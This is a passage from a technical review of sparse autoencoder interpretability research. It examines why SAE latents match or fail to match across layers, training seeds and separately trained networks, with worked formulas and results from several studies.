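A match rate between layers usually counts every latent once, so a rare latent for "Tro" counts as much as one the reconstruction depends on. Weighting each latent by its contribution to the reconstruction would reduce the effect of seed noise.

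### Different latents in the same subspace

Unstable latents, which fail to reappear individually, may still describe the same part of the activation space together. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the decoder directions for stable and unstable latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions the directions spread over. In samples of equal size, it was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones, out of a possible 768.

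They then took the $r$ main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE and found that these captured nearly as much of the unstable latents in another SAE as in the first. This comparison is most informative when $r$ is small, because even 500 random dimensions would capture about 65% of the squared length of any direction. In a separate test, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

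Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with a synthetic set of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight features at equal strength. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspaces those latents spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

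The SAEs disagreed about individual directions because several sets of latents can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. But the example suggests that a latent may also lack a match in the next layer because the next SAE covers the same subspace with different latents.

### Do matched latents have the same effect?

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li tested whether latents that match by direction also have the same effect on the network. The test removes a latent's contribution from a layer of an image model, separately removes its match from another seed, and compares the resulting changes in the model's output. If these changes are $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the error is

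$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

summed over 500 test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP:

| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | L0 | Both cosines above 0.7 | Similar effect on output |
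|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

Every pair that passed in these settings had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, but many pairs above that threshold failed, including 208 of 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. When Li matched latents to SAEs with random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed.

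One can see why a cosine of 0.7 is too low by comparing what the two latents add at the edited layer. Let $c$ be their decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between their activation records, and $r$ the size of the second record relative to the first. The error at that layer is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

When $c=0.7$, the error is at least 0.51, even if the activations are perfectly proportional ($\rho=1$) and the size is the most favourable ($r=0.7$). An error of 0.25 or less requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. When this formula was applied to activations on a separate set of images, it correctly predicted the output test result for all but 23 to 34 pairs in each setting.

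The pass rates may not hold for language models. Each SAE was trained on at most about a million activation vectors, each used at least 80 times, while the main GPT-2 SAEs were trained on a billion tokens. The three settings also differ in several ways, so the table does not show whether the large L0 at layer 6 caused the low rate there. The limit on the decoder cosine does hold for language models, because it follows from the geometry. If two latents in GPT-2 have a cosine of 0.7, removing one cannot change the stream at that layer in nearly the same way as removing the other.

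### Measuring both rates on one model

A study could separate seed noise from changes between layers by training several SAEs at each of two adjacent layers. Five seeds per layer would give ten pairs of dictionaries within each layer and 25 pairs across the two. Every SAE should have the same type, size and L0, and every comparison should use the same test. The match rate within a layer then serves as a ceiling for the match rate across layers, since a dictionary for the next layer is unlikely to match better than a second dictionary for the same layer.

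Suppose 75% of latents have a match in another dictionary for their own layer, and 45% have a match in a dictionary for the next layer. A match across layers requires that the feature persists and that the second training run finds it. If these two events are independent, the match rate across layers is the persistence rate times the match rate within a layer, so

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{0.45}{0.75}=0.60.$$

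The raw figures suggest that 55% of the features disappear or change. After the correction, only 40% do.

The result depends heavily on independence. Take 1,000 latents, each standing for one feature, of which 500 reappear in every training run and 500 in half of the runs. On average, 750 have a match within the layer. At least three different patterns of persistence produce 450 matches across layers:

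| Persistence of the 500 that always reappear | Persistence of the 500 that reappear half the time | Matches across layers | True overall persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 300 + 150 = 450 | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 400 + 50 = 450 | 50% |
| 40% | 100% | 200 + 250 = 450 | 70% |

The second pattern is plausible for language models. Unstable latents often respond to the spelling of a word, and later layers tend to represent more abstract properties. If the features that SAEs don't reliably find are also the ones the network soon drops, the corrected figure of 60% is too high.

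The threshold can bias the estimate the other way. Suppose two training runs on the same layer find directions for a feature that have a cosine of 0.8, and the network rotates the feature between two layers by an angle whose cosine is 0.85. Either change alone would pass a threshold of 0.7. But if the changes are at right angles, as unrelated changes in high dimensions nearly are, the combined cosine is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, so the pair fails the threshold and the feature seems to have disappeared.

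The two layers may also have different ceilings. If the match rate within a layer were 65% in the first layer and 85% in the second, a match rate of 45% between them would be 69% of the first ceiling but 53% of the second. Real layers differ in this way. In the GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents, the unstable share fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10.

Balcells and colleagues found that the unmatched share rises to 80% in the later layers of GPT-2. If seed noise caused this rise, the later layers should be the least stable across seeds, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that later layers were more stable. This is only indirect evidence, because they used different SAEs and a different test. For Gemma 2, the unstable share fell from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. That agrees with the better matches that Balagansky and colleagues found in later layers, but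 the fall seems too small to explain much of the improvement.

Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to the full design. They trained 21 SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 and checked which latents had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with a latent in the next layer. Stable latents were much more likely to have such a match, but this difference would appear even if all features persisted equally often. An unstable latent appears in at most 5% of the other dictionaries for its own layer, so it would be unlikely to appear in a dictionary for the next layer either.

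They did not divide the match rate across layers by the rate within a layer, and no other published study seems to report both rates for one model. The size of the correction in a real network is therefore unknown. Figures from different studies can't be combined to estimate it, because the studies use different thresholds and SAEs.

A study could avoid much of the correction by following only stable latents and looking for each one in all the dictionaries of the next layer. If a stable latent had no match in any of 21 dictionaries, the choice of seed would be an unlikely explanation. However, the result would apply only to features that SAEs find reliably.

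Another option is to build more stable dictionaries first. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed GPT-2's residual stream about as well as an ordinary one, though some of its latents became less stable during the training.

### Starting two layers from the same weights

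Seed noise would also shrink if the SAEs for different layers had the same starting weights, as the Gemma Scope SAEs do. The team that built them told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues used these SAEs for SAE Match, and Paulo and Belrose argue that the good matches between layers probably depend on the shared seed. Laptev and colleagues' flow graphs for Gemma 2 also use Gemma Scope SAEs.

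It is unclear how much the shared seed helped. If latents had stayed close to their common starting points, latents with the same index would resemble each other across layers. Balagansky and colleagues found high error until they reordered the latents, so training did not preserve the original pairing. A shared start could still have led two SAEs to similar dictionaries in a different order. If it did, SAEs for two layers with the same seed might match better than two SAEs for one layer with different seeds, and the match within one layer would not be a reliable ceiling. Comparisons across layers should use different seeds too.

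Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, trained a JumpReLU SAE for every layer of Pythia-160M on a billion tokens. They then used the trained weights of each SAE as the starting point for training an SAE on the next or previous layer. After another 100 million tokens, these SAEs reconstructed the residual stream about as well as those trained from scratch, and sometimes better.

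Copying the weights also preserves the numbering of the latents, so researchers can compare latent 12 in the original SAE with latent 12 in the new one without searching for a match. For each latent, Ghilardi and colleagues compared the tokens that activate it most and the output tokens that its direction makes most and least likely. For many latents, especially the most interpretable ones, these tokens stayed much the same. They warn that this "feature transfer" may keep an SAE from finding features specific to the new layer.

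A match between two such SAEs is weak evidence of persistence, because the latent was already there when training on the new layer began. Training tends to keep the old direction if it still helps to reconstruct the stream, even when an SAE trained from scratch would have found a different one. A mismatch is more informative, because the latent changed even though its starting point favoured keeping it. But some latents might also have changed with more training on their original layer. To check this, one could train a second copy of the SAE on its original layer for the same number of tokens and subtract the change seen there.

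## How much of the mismatch comes from the choice of basis

Two dictionaries can describe the same activations differently even without any randomness in their training, because parts of every such description are arbitrary. Some of these parts can vary freely between adjacent layers of one network, while the residual stream holds others nearly fixed:

| Arbitrary choice | Can it differ between adjacent layers? |
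|---|---|
| Order of the latents | Yes |
| Scale of activations and directions | Yes |
| Axes within a multidimensional feature | Yes |
| Level of detail, which depends on dictionary size | Yes, even between dictionaries of equal size |
| Coordinates of the whole activation space | Only slightly, if the network has residual connections |

Reordering the latents and normalising their directions takes care of order and scale. The other choices are harder to undo.

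### Two dictionaries for one plane

Some features may need more than one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the weekday names as a cycle. A cycle lies in a plane, and any two perpendicular axes in that plane describe it equally well. Sparsity favours certain axes if the activations cluster along them, but if the activations are spread evenly around the circle, every orientation of the axes gives the same loss.

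Suppose that two layers carry the same plane, and that the dictionary for layer B has axes 45 degrees away from those for layer A:

| | B1 = (0.707, 0.707, 0) | B2 = (−0.707, 0.707, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **A1 = (1, 0, 0)** | 0.707 | −0.707 |
| **A2 = (0, 1, 0)** | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The highest cosine between an A axis and a B axis is 0.707, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.75, even though both pairs of axes describe every vector in the plane exactly. For example, the vector (3, 1, 0) equals both 3 A1 + 1 A2 and 2.83 B1 − 1.41 B2. SAE activations cannot be negative, so a real SAE would need two opposite latents per axis, or four per plane, but the highest cosine would still be 0.707.

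The result also depends on the number of latents per plane. With eight evenly spaced latents in each dictionary, every latent is within 22.5 degrees of one in the other dictionary, so its best cosine is at least 0.92 and it has a match. In four dimensions, two sets of axes can be arranged so that no cosine between them exceeds 0.5.

### Principal angles

Principal angles compare the planes and ignore the axes. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until one subspace runs out of dimensions. To compute them, choose perpendicular unit axes for each subspace and write them as the columns of two matrices, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values $\sigma_i$ (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along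 its main directions) of the product:

$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i\!\left(Q_A^\top Q_B\right).$$

In the example, this product is the table of cosines above. It is a pure rotation and stretches nothing, so both singular values are 1 and both principal angles are zero. If B1 and B2 were instead (0.707, 0, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0, 0.707), the best cosine would still be 0.707, but the singular values would be 1 and 0, because the two planes would share one line and otherwise be perpendicular.

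Comparing subspaces by their principal angles requires deciding beforehand which latents belong together. Two complete dictionaries usually both span the whole activation space, so all the principal angles between them are zero whatever the latents represent. Small groups of latents are more informative than large ones, as they are when comparing subspaces across dictionary seeds. Even so, two groups could span the same plane but represent weekdays at one layer and months at the next. To rule this out, one can check whether the same tokens land at corresponding positions in the plane at both layers.

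### Dictionary size

A larger dictionary can differ from a smaller one by adding features or by describing the same features in finer detail. To distinguish the two, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, in which they add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent is "novel" and carries information that the smaller SAE missed. They call it a "reconstruction latent" if the reconstruction gets worse, which means the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had.

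They applied this to eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, latents with a highest similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. They set the cut-off at 0.4 for Gemma Scope. The same cosine threshold therefore does not separate new information from old equally well in every model.

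They then turned small GPT-2 SAEs into larger ones step by step, from 768 latents to 12,288. At each step they added the larger SAE's novel latents, then swapped groups of similar latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE. Both operations improved reconstruction on average. The additions raised L0, while the swaps lowered it because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents.

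Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if combining them. An example from the paper shows why sparsity encourages this. Objects that come in three colours and three shapes need only six latents, two of which fire for each object. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one fires. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of equal strength, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.707 with each. At a threshold of 0.75, none of the 15 latents in the two dictionaries has a match in the other. The principal angles between the subspaces they span are still all zero, because each combination is a sum of two of the original directions.

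To look for such combinations in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilds each direction from a few "meta-latents". For example, it split a latent for Einstein into meta-latents including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. Many meta-latents resembled latents from smaller SAEs. These results show that latents can be divided further, but not whether the network computes with Einstein as a unit or with the parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a uniquely correct set of units exists, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

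Adjacent layers usually get dictionaries of the same size, but these may not have the same level of detail. If one layer has more features to represent, its SAE may have only six latents left for coloured shapes, while the next layer's SAE has nine. The colours and shapes would then seem to vanish even though the network had carried them forward unchanged. Stitching could help here too, by adding an unmatched latent from layer 7 to the layer-8 SAE and checking whether the reconstruction of layer 8 improves. An improvement would suggest that layer 8 still contains something its own SAE missed.

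### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one latent as a dictionary grows. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example in a layer-0 SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with lowercase "l", and another on tokens that start with uppercase "L". A classifier using both latents recognised words starting with either form much better than a classifier using only one.

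If layer A has one latent for the letter and layer B has this pair, whose halves fire equally often, each half has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the original. That is below Balcells and colleagues' threshold of 0.95, so the original latent would be counted as disappearing and the two halves as new. Adding the two halves' activations would recover the match.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a layer-3 latent that seems to detect tokens starting with "S". It fires on most of them but not on "short", which has a separate latent in the SAE. The "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction to the stream.

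When Chanin and colleagues deleted the "short" latent's contribution, the model became much worse at naming the token's first letter. When they first removed the "S" component from that contribution, deleting the rest had no significant effect. For this token, the "short" latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the "S" latent normally supplies. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

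Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the cause in a small simulation. They trained an SAE with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions, one present in 25% of examples and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE learned a latent for the common feature that stayed off whenever the rarer one was present, and the latent for the rarer feature pointed along the sum of both. On an example with both features, separate latents would each fire at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. The combined latent gives the same reconstruction by firing at 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41.

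Suppose absorption happens in layer B but not in layer A. The broad latent keeps its direction but fires on fewer tokens, and losing more than about a tenth of its firings would put it below the 0.95 correlation threshold. The narrow latent fires on the same tokens as before, but in the simulation its direction would have a cosine of only 0.707 with its counterpart in layer A. Absorption can therefore prevent the broad latent from being matched by firing and the narrow latent from being matched by direction. In the real "short" latent, the absorbed component is so small that removing it would leave a cosine of 0.99 with the original direction, so only the broad latent would be likely to look unmatched.

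Sparsity also affects how reliably these latents fire. In Gemma Scope SAEs with low L0, the first-letter latents rarely fire on the wrong tokens but miss many of the right ones. In SAEs with high L0, they miss fewer of the right tokens but fire on more of the wrong ones. A change in L0 between two layers could therefore change which tokens activate a latent even if the network's information about first letters stayed the same. Chanin and colleagues' linear classifier, trained directly on the activation vectors, detected first letters better than any SAE latent did. Researchers can use such a classifier to check whether a property they can name in advance persists across layers, regardless of how an SAE divides the feature.

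### When a feature gets a stable latent

Dorrell's result that no latent in an ideal dictionary fires only when another does follows from more general conditions. Here, ideal means that no small change to the dictionary or its activations would lower the usual loss. For two latents with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ and an angle $\theta$ between their decoder directions, one of the conditions is

$$\min_{t:\,z_1(t)=0}\left(\frac{z_2(t)}{\bar z_2}-1\right)\le-\cos\theta\le\max_{t:\,z_1(t)=0}\left(\frac{z_2(t)}{\bar z_2}-1\right),$$

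where $\bar z_2$ is the average of $z_2$ over all tokens $t$. The minimum and maximum cover only tokens on which latent 1 is off. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

Take a latent for dogs that fires on 25% of tokens and a second latent that fires on 5%, both at strength 1. The second has an average activation of 0.05, so the expression in brackets is 19 when it is on and −1 when it is off:

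| When the second latent fires | Values while the dog latent is off | Angles allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of dogs | −1 and 19 | Any |
| Only without dogs, for example on cats | −1 and 19 | Any |
| Only with dogs, for example on labradors | −1 | 0 degrees |

A labrador latent could satisfy the condition only if it pointed in exactly the same direction as the dog latent. Splitting solves this problem by giving each breed its own latent, while absorption does so by narrowing the dog latent to dogs other than labradors. In both cases, latents that used to fire together become mutually exclusive.

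More generally, Dorrell finds that latents can be stable, even if they are strongly correlated, when turning one off does not restrict the range of the others' activations. Mutually exclusive categories are stable when their directions are perpendicular and some tokens belong to none of them. If about half of all tokens belong to none, the categories are stable at any angle. Two latents that are never both off cannot have closely aligned directions.

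In a very large dictionary, features can keep splitting almost without limit. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on a token, a new latent pointing along that token's activation vector could replace them at a lower sparsity penalty. In the extreme, each token could get its own latent. Adding latents therefore does not lead to a natural final list of features that two layers could share.

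The theory may also explain why Balcells and colleagues found no trace of vanished features in the reconstruction error. If an ideal dictionary has a dog latent but none for labradors, the dog latent's direction has to include part of the labrador direction, so the dictionary cannot leave the labrador direction in the error.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 3,700 frequently active latents, or about 14 million pairs. When he applied the same SAE to other layers, violations appeared and became more common with distance from layer 8, so a dictionary that suits one layer would need reorganising to suit the next. The violations could come from changes in the features themselves or only in how the layer-8 encoder reads them. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so an SAE may fail to find a feature at both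 layers even when they are met.

### Rotation between separately trained networks

Two networks trained from different network seeds, meaning different random starting weights, could have activation spaces that are rotated relative to each other. Such a rotation would change every direction at once. It is possible because the residual stream has no privileged basis, so nothing forces the networks to use the same coordinates.

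McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70M. He applied an SAE trained on one network to the activations of the others. From the third layer onwards, it did worse than predicting the average vector for every token. He then looked for the best rotation of one space onto the other, which statisticians call a Procrustes fit. The two networks process the same text, and their activation vectors, minus the average, form the rows of the matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$. The fit finds

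$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\|A_2O-A_1\|_F,$$

where the condition $O^\top O=I$ allows only rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A singular value decomposition $A_2^\top A_1=U\Sigma V^\top$ gives the solution directly as $R=UV^\top$.

After this rotation, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the other networks. The rotations' average distance from the identity (no rotation) was 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for random rotations in 512 dimensions. McCann concludes that the networks learn the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

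The recovered reconstruction may show only that the rotation aligned the covariances, not that the networks share features. In a small network that McCann also studied, an SAE explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Firing patterns are a better test. After rotation, the average correlation between a latent's activations on two Pythia networks rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so rotation accounts for part of the difference but leaves much of it unexplained.

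Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotation. McCann trained SAEs separately on the Pythia networks, and their decoder directions had an average best cosine of 0.91–0.93 at intermediate layers before any rotation. He suggests that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a random rotation would also turn the decoder directions, leaving best cosines of about 0.2. Each SAE was trained on only 65,536 token positions, so the decoders may match because the SAEs started from the same weights and changed little during training.

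### Why adjacent layers have less freedom to rotate

One can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, but only by applying the same rotation at every layer. This leaves every cosine between adjacent layers' decoder directions unchanged.

Rotating only one layer's output is much harder. Write the layer as $h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+f(h_{\ell-1})$, where $f$ is everything that its attention module and MLP add. To produce $Rh_\ell$ instead, they would have to add

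$$Rh_\ell-h_{\ell-1}=(R-I)h_{\ell-1}+Rf(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The first term on the right subtracts the old vector and adds it back in its new direction. If $R$ turns every vector by 90 degrees, this term is 1.41 times as long as the old vector. Even for a turn of 20 degrees, it is 0.35 times as long. A layer could learn to write this term, but because of the residual connection, it can't change coordinates without doing so.

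Measurements on Pythia-70M fit this account. Lawson and colleagues' layer-2 SAE explained about 56% of the variance at layer 3, whereas SAEs transferred between separately trained networks had negative explained variance at comparable depths. The comparison is rough because the SAEs and procedures differ. The first layer may be an exception to the general stability, since Cho and colleagues found low overlap there in GPT-2.

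A network without residual connections lacks this protection. Suppose that a layer outputs a vector $h$ through a linear map, and the next layer reads it with weights $W$. Since

$$Wh=(WR^\top)(Rh),$$

one can rotate the output and adjust the next layer's weights to cancel the rotation. The network behaves identically, but the cosines between dictionaries for adjacent layers can take almost any value. Comparing when latents fire avoids the problem, because an SAE's encoder can rotate along with the activations. If an activation function such as ReLU acts separately on each coordinate of $h$, the free changes shrink to reordering and positive rescaling.

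A Procrustes fit between adjacent layers would remove any rotation shared by all features, but it preserves the angles between features, so it can't correct for features that rotate by different amounts. The tuned lens, which is more flexible, gave mixed results. A flexible map can also hide real change by mapping an old feature's direction onto that of a new feature that fires on similar tokens. Reporting match rates on held-out tokens, with and without the fit, would make such false matches easier to detect.

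### Alignment hidden by superposition

The residual connection doesn't align the neurons inside MLPs, because each layer has its own neurons. Even if two sets of neurons encode the same features, superposition can make them look different. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) showed how this affects one-to-one matching. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature, while each neuron in another mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally, the best correlations fall to $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.58 for three features. If both networks mix features in pairs but the pairs differ, two neurons that share one feature have a correlation of 0.5.

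They tested this on small networks that compressed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, training two networks from different seeds at each size. Replacing the neurons with SAE latents substantially raised the matching score for 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for 8, where the two networks had fewer features in common.

In image models, SAEs improved the match between network seeds at both layers tested in a vision transformer and at a late layer of ResNet50, but worsened it at an intermediate ResNet50 layer. Longon and colleagues suggest that the features at that layer may already be fairly well separated, so the SAE's errors do more harm than good. They can't check this directly because the true features of these networks are unknown. More broadly, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that sparse features usually align better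 across different models than the dense vectors they come from.

Using SAEs on both sides can worsen the measured match, however. Longon and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. Predicting neurons from SAE latents generally worked better than predicting them from neurons, but predicting one SAE's latents from another's worked worse in all but one case. The researchers suspect that the errors of the two SAEs add up. This could also lower the measured agreement between dictionaries for adjacent layers.

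## Whether a match shows computation or only copying

Training seeds, dictionary sizes and choices of basis can hide features that two layers share. But two dictionaries can also match closely even if the layer between them computed nothing of interest, because the residual stream carries earlier vectors forward and the input text has its own patterns.

### The argument from agreement

The case for treating matched latents as real features starts with the fact that two separately fitted dictionaries contain many of the same latents. Chance can't explain this overlap, so the two dictionaries must have a common cause, and the best candidate is a set of features that the network uses.

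Dictionaries agree on only some latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* concludes that SAEs do not uncover a "universal" set of features, and attributes this to the many local optima of the SAE loss. The argument can still proceed using only the latents that match.

Chance rarely produces high cosines in hundreds of dimensions, but the SAEs themselves may cause the matches. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) noticed that the SAE loss levels off early in training, while the decoder directions are still near their random starting values. As baselines, they trained SAEs with frozen or restricted parts on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary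 SAEs, and 0.73 for targeted editing of the model, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

Suppose SAEs for two layers start from the same weights, and training rotates each decoder direction until its cosine with its starting value is 0.8. If the rotations in the two SAEs are unrelated, directions that started out identical will end with a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if the layers share no features. This is another reason to compare layers with SAEs trained from different seeds.

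The weakest step is from a common cause to features that the network uses. McCann compared two-layer transformers trained from different network seeds. At the later points in the stream, at least 98% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was 0.89. Yet predictions about what each component does transferred poorly between networks, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. Dictionaries can therefore agree on directions even when the networks use them differently. Between layers of one network, copying and patterns in the text could also produce such agreement.

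### How much similarity copying produces

Suppose a layer adds an update $u$ to the old vector $h$, at right angles to it and $r$ times as long. The right angle makes $h\cdot u$ zero, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the new vector, so

$$\cos(h,h+u)=\frac{h\cdot(h+u)}{\|h\|\,\|h+u\|}=\frac{\|h\|^2}{\|h\|\sqrt{\|h\|^2+r^2\|h\|^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

The cosine is 0.958 for $r=0.3$ and still 0.707 for $r=1$, when the update is as long as the old vector. A random update of the same length would give nearly the same values, because a random vector in hundreds of dimensions is almost at right angles to $h$.

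The formula also applies to single features. Suppose a layer with random weights responds to each feature direction $f_i$ by adding an unrelated direction $g_i$, $r$ times as strongly. The feature then points along $f_i+r g_i$, which has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ with $f_i$. With $r=0.3$, every matched pair in ideal dictionaries for the two layers would have a cosine of 0.958, and the activations of matched latents would be exactly proportional. Removing an upstream latent from the stream would also stop its match from firing, as could have happened in the ablation check on GPT-2. The layer would therefore pass tests of direction, firing and causal effect even though its weights are random.

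Real updates need not be at right angles to the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures the cosine $c$ between each module's output and the stream. If features are orthogonal, the paper explains, a cosine of zero corresponds to writing a new feature, a negative cosine to erasing one and a positive cosine to strengthening one. In general,

$$\cos(h,h+u)=\frac{1+rc}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}},$$

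so with $r=1$ the similarity is 0.866 for $c=0.5$ and 0.5 for $c=-0.5$. A cosine of zero is weak evidence of a new feature, however, since a random update would also produce it.

Copying can even make later layers match better. In an untrained transformer, normalisation gives every module's output the same expected length, while the stream grows as these outputs are added to it. If the embedding and all the updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the vector after $k$ updates has length $\sqrt{k+1}$, and its cosine with the previous vector is $\sqrt{k/(k+1)}$. That is 0.71 after the first update and 0.95 after the tenth. This effect could partly explain the better matches in the later layers of Gemma 2. Balagansky and colleagues conclude from their matches that certain features persist over several layers, but copying would be enough to explain that persistence. In the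 upper layers, reusing the earlier reconstruction worked as well as matching.

Layers in trained networks are often even more similar than unrelated updates would make them. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) studies sixteen language models with a measure that falls as a model's layers become more alike. Unrelated updates would give a value of $2L/(L+1)$ for $L$ layers, or 1.94 for 32 layers. Models with 7 billion parameters or more scored between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers. Correlation between different layers' updates explains most of the gap between the models' scores and the value for unrelated updates. According to the paper, a low score does not show that a model underuses its layers.

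### Structure that comes from the text

Two SAEs can learn different latents even when trained on the same layer, so copying activations from one layer to the next does not by itself make the latents match. When they do match, the activation vectors must contain some structure that both SAEs reliably find. That structure may come from the network's training or from the text.

Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "features of the activations", which help explain the statistics of a layer's vectors, from "features of the model", which the network's own computations use. A comment on the post gives an example that the post's writers accept. Suppose the data lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and an MLP only rotates the plane. Nothing in the MLP depends on the curve, but a crosscoder trained on the activations before and after the MLP would still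 divide the curve into distinct latents. Two separate SAEs could also divide it the same way, and their latents would then fire on the same inputs.

How often a feature occurs in the text also affects whether an SAE finds it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activation vectors with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. SAEs for two layers may therefore match mainly on features that are common in the text.

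### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

An untrained transformer still copies vectors forward and still receives ordinary text, but it has learned no computation. This makes it a useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

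| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

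Most of the SAEs were TopK, with 32 active latents per vector and 64 times as many latents as dimensions. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents. In the main test, called fuzzing, the model was given text with some tokens marked and predicted from the description whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

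For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In smaller models, the randomised versions did somewhat worse than the trained versions. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar for trained and randomised networks.

Trained and randomised networks differed more in their latents than in their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained networks, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in randomised networks because most latents fired on one or a few tokens. For example, in the 6.9-billion-parameter model with all weights re-randomised, a layer-20 latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

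The "Stark" latent probably reflects both copying and the text. The token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and that embedding is still detectable after twenty layers of random updates. Neighbouring layers may well have a similar latent, which would produce a chain of matches like the one for "panic" in GPT-2 small. Long chains for single words are therefore weak evidence that the network computes anything with those words.

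Heap and colleagues explain with a simple model how sparse structure can survive random weights. If a layer's vectors are $x=Dz$ plus noise, where $z$ holds a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then

$$Wx=(WD)z+\text{noise}.$$

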